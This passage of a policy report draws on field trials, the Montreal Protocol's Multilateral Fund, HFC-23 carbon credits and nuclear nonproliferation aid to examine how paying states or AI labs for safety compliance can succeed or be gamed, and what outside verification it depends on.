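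The results in Uganda and Punjab may differ because compliance required different things. A Ugandan forest owner complies by leaving trees alone, although that means giving up income, while a Punjabi farmer has to rent equipment. A lab that only has to postpone a release is like the forest owner, so payment afterwards might be enough. A lab that must first hire testers and rent chips is more like the farmer, so an advance might help even if the lab could keep the money without complying.

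A large programme in Punjab would probably need to monitor fields by satellite instead of inspecting them individually. In the trial, the satellite method classified 82% of fields correctly. Jack and colleagues note that classification errors would make the contract riskier for farmers, who could lose the payment despite complying.

### Certain audits and missing money

A burned field is easier to detect than a misspent grant. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, examined 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with a government grant, typically of $8,800. Each normally had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts and had officials tell all the study villages there, 283 in total, that an audit was certain. Auditors visited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction to show that the threat was real.

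Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village claimed to have spent.

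Telling villages that they would certainly be audited reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to just under 20%. That is a substantial improvement, but nearly a fifth of the money was still missing.

The reason is probably that raising the audit rate from 4% to 100% still left the probability of detection far below 100%. The auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than evidence that could prove a crime. Prosecutions were also rare, although the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Project officials responded by giving more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another that was harder to punish.

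The villages already received the money in stages: 40% at the start, 40% after a public meeting had approved their accounts, and 20% after a second meeting. Because all the villages were paid this way, the trial does not show how much theft the system prevented, but an average of 24% of spending was still missing. Only 30 to 50 people usually attended the meetings, most of them from the village elite. Payment in stages reduces the cost of an incentive only if someone checks each stage properly.

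Olken also tried to improve these checks in randomly chosen villages by sending out hundreds of invitations to village meetings, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending barely changed on average. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, probably because workers wanted to be paid, while few villagers had as strong a reason to check the amount of gravel.

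A later analysis of the same trial, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), is more favourable to local monitoring. It finds that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages that were not certain to be audited, but had no such effect in villages that were. The paper argues that people may make less effort to monitor a project when they expect official auditors to do it. If so, a funder that adds outside inspectors may gain less than expected because local people monitor less.

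### Changing who pays the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, whereas the auditors in Indonesia worked for the government. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with all 473 plants that had to submit such audits in two industrial regions.

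Under the existing system, plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most plants was less than the estimated cost of a proper audit, and some auditors apparently skipped some measurements. Rechecks showed that 29% of audits in the control group falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

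For a randomly chosen half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
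- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these rechecks.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% to about 6%. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same auditor for plants in both groups, so the new rules changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, which could lead it to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

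These results fit Bova and colleagues' case for taking money back from auditors who miss violations, even though the agency in Gujarat rechecked only one reading in five. Infrequent rechecks can deter habitual cheating because an auditor takes many readings. If an auditor falsifies ten, and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the agency has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one. Infrequent rechecks are much less effective against a single important false report.

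The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own, but it comes from a comparison over time, not from random assignment. A fund that paid evaluators centrally but left out the rechecks could not assume it would get the same result.

### From villages and factories to states and AI labs

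The lesson from Gujarat may carry over to AI better than most, because an evaluator that depends on labs for its contracts has a similar reason to please them. The regulator's power is harder to reproduce, because a charity or foreign government that pays for an honest report on a lab cannot shut the lab down if the report is bad. It may only be able to withhold the next payment.

In all four field trials, partial success was valuable. Each acre that a farmer doesn't burn makes the air a little cleaner, so doubling compliance in Punjab was worthwhile even though most farmers still burned. Partial compliance also helps with AI harms that depend on total effort. But in a weakest-link case, such as the release of dangerous open-weight models, a payment that persuades 18% of developers may achieve almost nothing.

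The field trials also measured outcomes independently of reports that recipients or auditors had an interest in shaping. Satellites photographed the forests and fields, engineers dug up the roads, and a separate agency measured the plants' pollution. Without these checks, the standard contract in Punjab would have looked like a modest success. An AI funder would often have to judge safety from tests that the lab helped run, on a model whose weights the lab controls.

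Small samples create another difficulty. Jayachandran and colleagues could compare 60 villages with 61 others and expect most chance differences to average out. If a funder paid three of six labs at random, one unusually careful lab could determine the result. The labs would also react to each other far more than forest owners in separate villages do. If an unpaid lab shortened its tests to overtake a subsidised rival, the subsidy would look more effective than it was, because the comparison would count the unpaid lab's extra risk as a benefit of the subsidy.

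Such reactions may appear only when a programme grows. Jack and colleagues warn that a large scheme in Punjab could drive up the rental price of scarce machinery, so that part of the subsidy would go to the machines' owners. Skilled AI evaluators are also scarce, and a fund that paid many labs to hire them at once might mostly raise their salaries.

States also differ from farmers and forest owners in that the government receiving the money is often not the party that must change its behaviour. Jack and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Indonesia in which community training, combined with payments to village governments for preventing forest fires, had no effect on fires. A village government has to influence a few hundred or a few thousand neighbours, while a national government that accepted money for AI safety would have to influence companies with their own investors and customers,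 and some of those companies could move abroad.

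## The ozone fund and the carbon credits for HFC-23

Since 1991, richer countries have used the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund to pay poorer ones to make their chemical companies comply with the treaty. The protocol, agreed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far. A separate carbon-credit scheme paid chemical plants to destroy a waste gas called HFC-23, and some of them responded by producing more of it.

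### How the Fund pays for compliance

Richer parties contribute on the United Nations scale, and no party's share exceeds 22%, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's own technical experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Developing countries are eligible if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) per person a year when the treaty took effect for them, or at some point before 1999. The Fund has supported 144 of these countries.

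The Multilateral Fund's first budget worked as a side payment to China and India in particular. In 1990, the parties offered $160 million, plus up to $80 million if more countries joined, above all these two. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund lists a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993, while the panel gives $240 million, and the difference matches the extra $80 million in the offer.

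The Fund pays incremental costs. The panel's list of these includes converting factories, buying patents, training staff, retiring equipment early and importing substitutes. Suppose a foam factory needs new machinery for $500,000 but would have spent $100,000 on replacements anyway. The new chemical also adds $50,000 a year to its costs, and the Fund covers two years of that. The incremental cost is $400,000 for the machinery plus $100,000 for the chemical, or $500,000 in total. If a foreign company owns a fifth of the factory, the Fund deducts a fifth and pays $400,000. It may pay less, because it also limits the grant per kilogram of chemical eliminated.

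This calculation leaves out what the recipient gains from a healthier ozone layer. The Fund therefore pays more than the compliance gap, but it avoids an argument about how much each country values that gain.

Even the costs are uncertain. The panel estimated the next three years' cost of phasing out the use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs but also harm the ozone layer. It got $549 million using the Fund's official cost limits for factories and $428 million using the past costs of similar conversions.

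An Executive Committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipients approves the projects. Giving recipients half the seats may reduce the kind of distrust that Jack and colleagues found among farmers in Punjab. The committee meets twice a year, according to a statement in Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. UNIDO is one of four international agencies that prepare and carry out the projects.

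For larger programmes, the committee signs a multi-year agreement with a country and releases the money in instalments. Before an instalment, an independent check must confirm that national consumption stayed below the agreed limit. If it did not, the committee can cut the funding by a set amount for each kilogram over the limit.

The final instalment can be small. For HCFCs, the committee's rule is to hold back 10% of the money for refrigeration repair and servicing until the last year. The compliance condition implies that so small a payment is a weak incentive to complete the phase-out. But the Fund has moved from CFCs to HCFCs and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. A country that cheated at the end of one programme would have put the next one at risk, so Kumar's problem of a last round has mostly not arisen.

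When a country misses a target, the treaty's Implementation Committee usually asks it for a dated plan to return to compliance. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend treaty privileges such as access to the Fund. In 2025 the meeting adopted nine decisions that the committee had proposed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). A developing country can give notice that it cannot comply because money or technology from donors has not arrived, and the other parties must consider this before they start proceedings against it.

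By the end of 2025, the committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, 87% of them complete. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This includes $360 million of new money, almost a third less than the $525.6 million in the previous round, and $335 million left over from earlier years.

allAfrica's *Rwanda* gives the panel's latest estimate of what recipients need as $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, so the new budget covers between 41% and 57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. Many delegates said that it did not match the real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

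### How much the money contributed

Developing countries received extra time as well as money. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, while developing countries with special terms under the treaty, known as Article 5 parties, had to freeze their use only in 1999 and end it by 2010. The delay let factories wear out their old machines before replacing them, and by then companies elsewhere had spent years making the substitutes better and cheaper.

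The treaty also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and the restrictions extend to some products that contain them. The OECD describes this approach as novel. It resembles Carraro and Siniscalco's idea of linking an agreement to a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

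Customers abroad can have a similar effect without any treaty rule. The American climate policy institute C2ES (2015) noted that many developing countries export air conditioners and refrigerators. Their manufacturers had to move away from HFCs soon or lose sales in countries that were banning products containing them.

Some countries would have cut CFCs without the treaty. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, studied the cuts that 61 countries made in the late 1980s and concluded that they were consistent with each country acting voluntarily in its own interest, with richer countries doing more. That weakens the case for crediting the treaty with the early cuts, but it is little guide to how poorer countries, for which the Fund was designed, would have acted in the 1990s.

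The evidence that the Fund mattered comes mainly from the history of the negotiations. DeSombre and Kauffman (1996), in *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund*, call it a partial success and credit it with helping to bring large developing countries into the treaty. China and India joined after the offer of money, which supports this view. But the parties agreed on the Fund in 1990 as part of a larger bargain, so the timing would also be consistent with the trade restrictions being the main reason these countries joined.

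Russia is a partial comparison because it was not eligible for the Fund and had no extra years to comply. It missed the 1996 deadline and stopped producing CFCs only at the end of 2000, after donors had paid through the World Bank to close its factories. The money seems to have helped, although other parties had also restricted Russia's exports. By contrast, South Korea and Singapore had the later deadlines and phased out CFCs without taking money from the Fund, though both were much richer than most recipients.

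The Fund has approved $174.5 million for HFC plans in 91 countries, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's description of the 2016 agreement to reduce HFCs. A United Nations official quoted by allAfrica said the Fund's investments in such plans were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Dividing the funding by the tonnage gives a price of about $2.20 a tonne, but this assumes that all of those emissions would have occurred without the Fund, which the official totals can't establish.

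UNIDO reports that companies in Brazil are already converting production lines beyond those the Fund pays for. It takes this as a sign that projects lead to wider investment, which may be right. But conversion may also have become profitable, and some of the subsidised companies might soon have paid for it themselves.

Nearly every poor country received the money, the delay and the trade threat together, so no calculation can fully separate their effects. The new budget may provide some evidence. If recipients meet their targets with about half the money the panel says they need, either the estimates were too high or the other incentives are stronger than the panel assumed.

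### CFC-11 and what the reports missed

China was the Fund's largest recipient and the hardest test of its monitoring. In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. It later added about $54 million to help foam manufacturers stop using CFC-11, which makes the bubbles in insulating foam. China reported that, apart from small exempted uses, it had ended production in 2007, well before the 2010 deadline.

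CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about half a century, so its concentration falls slowly even when nobody produces it. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, above the 2002–2012 average, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

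Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, and changes in air circulation can affect measurements. Montzka and colleagues found that these explanations could not account for most of the rise in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained more of other gases typical of emissions from eastern Asia. The team concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

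Finding the source required stations much closer to it. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from one island in South Korea and another in Japan. They combined the peaks in concentration with wind models to trace where the polluted air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

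Increased emissions from eastern China explained at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase elsewhere, but the existing monitoring stations did not cover large parts of the world. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, interviewed Chinese foam companies and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

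The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) measured a drop of 18,000 tonnes in one year, back to roughly the level of 2008–2012. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level by 2019. It suggests that prompt reporting and action by China's government and industry may have prevented a serious delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

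Exposure and enforcement probably explain much of this fall, but perhaps not all. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals had dropped one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may remain in eastern China, mostly in new foam that will leak for decades.

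The payments may well have closed the factories they were meant to close, but a grant to one producer does not stop another from starting later. Illegal producers do not report their output to the governments that report to the Fund, so only atmospheric measurements covered all producers, whether or not they had received money.

In 2018 and 2019, the parties responded with decisions on unexpected emissions. The Multilateral Fund has also separated project evaluation from routine monitoring and given evaluation to a more independent officer. The parties have since tried to extend atmospheric monitoring, and by 2025 experts had selected ten possible locations for new measurements. But in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on how new stations would operate. According to EcoPortal, possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control over their data. A state may also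 hesitate because a station on its territory could expose its own violations.

### Credits that rewarded making more waste

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UNIDO. Destroying it is cheap, so it was an obvious candidate for the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty. Projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they avoided, and richer countries bought the credits to meet their emissions targets.

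The scheme at first counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 credits. For a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and a credit price of €10, this gives the following revenue:

| HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 1.17 million | €11.7 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | 3.51 million | €35.1 million |

Improving the process to cut the waste from 3% to 1% would have cost the company €23.4 million a year in lost credits. At 3%, each kilogram of refrigerant brought in about €3.50 in credits, probably more than its selling price.

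Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits expected by 2012 would cost buyers €4.7 billion, while destroying the HFC-23 would cost less than €100 million.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this. They excluded new plants, limited credits to each plant's past output of HCFC-22, and capped the creditable ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 at the plant's past ratio or 3%, whichever was lower. Plants earned no extra credits for exceeding these caps, but they still had an incentive to produce up to them.

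Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined the plants' own monitoring reports. Some plants had produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and more once they could again. Technical problems can also change how much HFC-23 a plant produces, so one swing would prove little, but a repeated match with the crediting rules is harder to explain as chance.

Russian plants provided stronger evidence under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation, which gave governments more control over the rules. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. All of them increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once a limit was removed and they could earn credits for the extra gas. This shows fairly directly that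 the caps had been limiting how much waste gas plants produced.

In 2011 the board of the Clean Development Mechanism lowered the maximum waste rate that could earn credits to 1%. A plant in the table with a 3% waste rate would then have earned the same €11.7 million as one with a 1% rate. The European Union, the main buyer, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in 2013.

The ban stopped the overpayment but left plant owners with little reason to keep running their incinerators. China subsidised the destruction of HFC-23 for some years, and India ordered its producers to pay for it themselves. Parties to the Kigali Amendment must now destroy the gas as far as practicable.

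Based on what China and India reported, global HFC-23 emissions should have been very low by 2017. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) instead found emissions of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest level on record. The gap between reports and measurements was still contentious at the 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In 2026 the parties only encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

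The Multilateral Fund now also pays to reduce HFC-23, but it bases payments on what the reductions cost. The panel estimates that this work and planning for cuts in HFC production will need only $11.8 million in 2027–2029. That total isn't directly comparable with the total for the credits, because it covers far fewer plants. The incentives clearly differ, though, because a plant that receives the cost of an incinerator gains nothing by making more gas to burn.

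The Fund also refuses to pay for converting factories built after a cut-off date, which is July 1995 for factories that use CFCs. Otherwise a company could have built such a factory just to be paid to convert it, much as a lab might threaten an unsafe release to get a subsidy.

The way the treaty sets limits on HFCs also has a weakness. For most developing countries, the limit depends partly on how much they used in 2020–2022, so importing more in those years raised it. The Ozone Secretariat reports that consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, just after that period. Some importers may have stocked up to raise their country's limit, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

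### How far the comparison with AI goes

Dangerous AI models resemble CFCs in that few companies make them and many countries use them. An AI safety fund could also calculate some incremental costs as the ozone fund does, such as evaluators' salaries and rented chips. But a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, so the ozone fund could pay for a factory's conversion once and the factory could keep selling refrigerators. A lab that withholds a model has no substitute to sell, and its costs continue as long as its rivals release their own models.

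Protecting the ozone layer also differs from preventing the release of dangerous open-weight models because the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort. The unreported CFC-11 did damage, but it did not cancel the benefit of other factories having stopped making CFCs.

The HFC-23 credits show the risk of paying by the amount of danger removed. A fund that paid labs for each dangerous ability they found and removed would make it profitable to train models with more such abilities. It would be safer for the fund to pay the cost of a fixed set of tests, or to exclude models trained after it announces its offer.

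The largest difference between these cases and AI safety is what outsiders can measure. CFC-11 eventually escapes into the atmosphere and drifts across borders to instruments that the factory's government does not control. Even so, researchers took about five years to discover the new emissions and another year to trace them. A lab that skips a safety test emits nothing that outsiders can measure, and a lab that trains a model it promised not to train leaves only indirect signs, such as electricity use. Anyone can see when a lab publishes a model's weights, but by then withholding a payment cannot prevent the release.

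## Payments and technology offered for nuclear restraint

While the ozone fund asked factories to make a different product, nuclear agreements require a state to give up military power or the chance of acquiring it. Richer states have tried to buy such restraint by financing the destruction of weapons, paying weapons scientists to do other work, and offering civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build a bomb.

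### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. That year the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help pay for securing and destroying them. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar, spent more than $10 billion over 25 years.

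The United States provided most of the aid as equipment and contractors' services, which are harder to divert than cash. The law also required a recipient to spend substantial resources of its own, help the United States verify the destruction, and keep material from old warheads out of new ones.

Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. The agency also credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 warheads. Launchers and submarines were fairly easy to check, because Americans could watch contractors cut them up and the START arms treaty provided separate inspections. But Russia dismantled the warheads at plants that Americans could not enter.

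It is hard to say how much the money influenced Ukraine's decision to give up its warheads. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in them, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances in 1994. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, which made the missiles less valuable to Ukraine.

The Ukrainian deal also shows that the recipient can be the one harmed by a broken promise. Ukraine gave up the warheads permanently, but the assurances it received depended on Russia's future conduct, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A state asked to give up a capability permanently now has reason to want payment that nobody can take back.

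### Disputes over access and the end in Russia

The United States paid for a storage facility at Mayak in Russia to hold plutonium and uranium from weapons. It has room for 25,344 containers, according to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor. As of 1999, Russia had not agreed to measures confirming that the plutonium came only from dismantled weapons, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Without them, Russia could have filled the facility with other plutonium and kept its warheads, and the United States would have paid for safe storage but no disarmament.

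The United States also spent $95.5 million on a plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel that Russia had promised to destroy, but Russia then said it had used the fuel for commercial space launches. The Inspector General also reports that Russia stopped a project for a plant to destroy solid rocket motors because it could not obtain the land. GAO put the cost of the two failures at almost $200 million and found that the Pentagon managed the programme more carefully afterwards.

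Some of the most dangerous sites were the hardest to enter. In 2003 GAO reported that Russia, citing national security, would not give American agencies the access they needed to design security improvements, verify their installation and check that they worked. As a result, the agencies could not help protect substantial portions of Russia's warheads and weapons-usable material. Russia had also failed to pay for the upkeep of equipment already installed, and the US Department of Energy planned to spend another $171 million on it.

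If the United States had refused to pay until Russia opened more sites, the weapons would have stayed where they were. In 2002 the administration declined to certify that Russia met the law's conditions, and Congress then allowed the president to waive them. The waivers remained contentious (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The United States faced the Samaritan's dilemma that Buchanan described, although its motive was its own safety. It could not credibly threaten to stop paying because it stood to lose too much from the weapons.

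The umbrella agreement that gave the work its legal basis expired in June 2013. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented the replacement as building on the programme's success. Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* reported that some current and former congressional staff saw it as phasing out the programme. A year later, the Arms Control Association said it was unclear whether Russia would maintain all the security upgrades the United States had paid for.

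The submarines and missiles that the programme scrapped stayed scrapped after it ended. But security systems have to keep working after the funder leaves, as do most AI safety measures.

### Grants for weapons scientists

In 1992 the United States, Russia and others founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay weapons scientists for civilian research. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The scientists would still know how to build missiles after the existing ones were scrapped, and Western governments feared that those left unpaid would work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

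By about 2010 the centre had made more than $850 million in grants and supported some 76,000 scientists, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. That is about $11,000 per scientist, and some of it paid for equipment and travel.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to leave for rogue states. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received such grants. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball put the share at 12% among grant recipients and 25% among the rest. She gave 21% for the whole sample, but the average for two equal groups would be 18.5%, so at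 least one of these three figures is imprecise.

The grants may not have caused the difference. Scientists who win foreign grants may have better prospects at home, or may already like the West more. Ball and Gerber have a partial answer, since scientists with Russian grants were no less willing to go. If the ability to win grants explained the difference, scientists with Russian grants should also have been less willing. But scientists with foreign grants could still have differed in their attitudes towards the West.

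If the grants caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points, one scientist in eight would have changed their mind, at a cost of about $85,000 for each scientist who did. That would be cheap if each of them could really have helped build a bomb. But the survey measured what people said they would consider, and very few would have received an offer.

The sample also missed many of the scientists who mattered most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. The survey instead covered people outside them whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The grant programme that the survey was evaluating also funded it.

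Even a large reduction may not be enough when one person can do the damage. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause harm without emigrating. Grants that kept professors in Russia also did not address the training of foreign students there. Parrish and Robinson (2000) note that Russian institutions were teaching these students weapons-related subjects. In 1998 the Russian government closed one such course for Iranians in St Petersburg.

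### Who received the money

The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which topped up scientists' salaries and tried to create civilian jobs for them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), released in January 2008, examined payment records for 97 of its projects:

| | Number | Share of the 6,453 people paid | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
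| Claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million |
| All participants | 6,453 | 100% | $25.1 million |

The groups in the first two rows overlap. The department's rules required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant Soviet-era experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

Under-reporting may explain some of this, because participants declared their own weapons experience and the Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly resisted the requirement to do so. It explains the participants' ages less well, since someone born in 1970 was only 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved.

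The department's review process had up to ten stages, but reviewers had little information. Russia refused to provide scientists' résumés, and three officials from American national laboratories said Russian law prohibited asking about the scientists' backgrounds. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. The department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term jobs, relying on good-faith reports from companies and institutes. It attributed 350 of them to one Russian institute, which told GAO it had employed only 160 people, mostly part-time.

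GAO interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at ten said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona (2008) reported Congressman John Dingell's worry that the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. GAO's figures show that young people were paid but don't show whether they went on to build weapons. Still, an institute that does both civilian and military research can use a grant for civilian work to stay open and keep its staff.

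Staff at one American laboratory defended paying scientists of any age because older experts can pass on their knowledge. They may be right, but by that reasoning the programme would never end. A senior Russian official had told GAO that the programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong. The department had no criteria for deciding when an institute should stop receiving aid, and it had expanded the programme to Iraq and Libya.

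The ISTC ended its work in Russia after President Medvedev announced the country's withdrawal in 2010. Russian officials had long complained that participation exposed Russia to espionage, and they considered the center's job done.

### Civilian technology in return for a promise

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty supports their access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. But reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb.

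India is the standard example of diverted nuclear aid. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in exchange for India's promise to use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and the expertise.

Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was typical. He compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. After allowing for factors such as wealth and military disputes, he found that countries that received more assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann suggests that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more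 confident that it will succeed.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a source of help that earlier work had left out. They separated its projects since 1972 into those on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and the rest. Help with the fuel cycle was significantly and substantially associated with seeking nuclear weapons. Most of the programme covers other areas, such as cancer treatment and farming, so a donor could leave out fuel-cycle help, the riskiest part, and still offer much of the reward.

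States that want weapons may seek civilian aid for that reason, which would produce the same correlation between aid and weapons programmes even if the aid had no effect. Suppose ten of 100 states secretly want a bomb, and eight of them seek and receive help with the fuel cycle, as do 22 of the other 90. If only those ten later start a weapons programme, the rate is 27% among aid recipients (eight of 30) and 3% among the others (two of 70), so the aid appears to multiply the risk by about nine.

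Fuhrmann replies that many states received aid before they decided to seek weapons, and that suppliers often gave it to strengthen allies or gain influence. This makes reverse causation less likely to be the full explanation. But a government can want to keep open the option of building a bomb for years before it makes a decision that historians can date.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) attributes the danger of proliferation mainly to sensitive help, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs, rather than to ordinary civilian cooperation. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) re-examined the variables used in this statistical literature and found that few reliably explained or predicted proliferation. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the statistical results.

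### Safeguards and dependence on the supplier

The main counter-argument is that a civilian programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a weapons programme, and makes sanctions more costly because the state depends on foreign fuel and equipment. Nicholas Miller argues this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, though he accepts that civilian programmes improve a state's technical capacity to build weapons. He attributes much of the resulting restraint to policies that governments adopted because they feared proliferation.

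South Korea's case supports his view. In the 1970s the country planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the plan after the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors. The threat worked because South Korea had come to depend on American nuclear assistance.

Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of a developing country's weapons capacity. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received foreign help but never built a bomb. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a country can receive foreign help without progressing towards a weapon.

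Of the violations Roberts considers in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, the IAEA detected only North Korea's. He doubts that inspectors could react quickly enough if nuclear material were diverted, and notes that states don't agree on how to handle violations.

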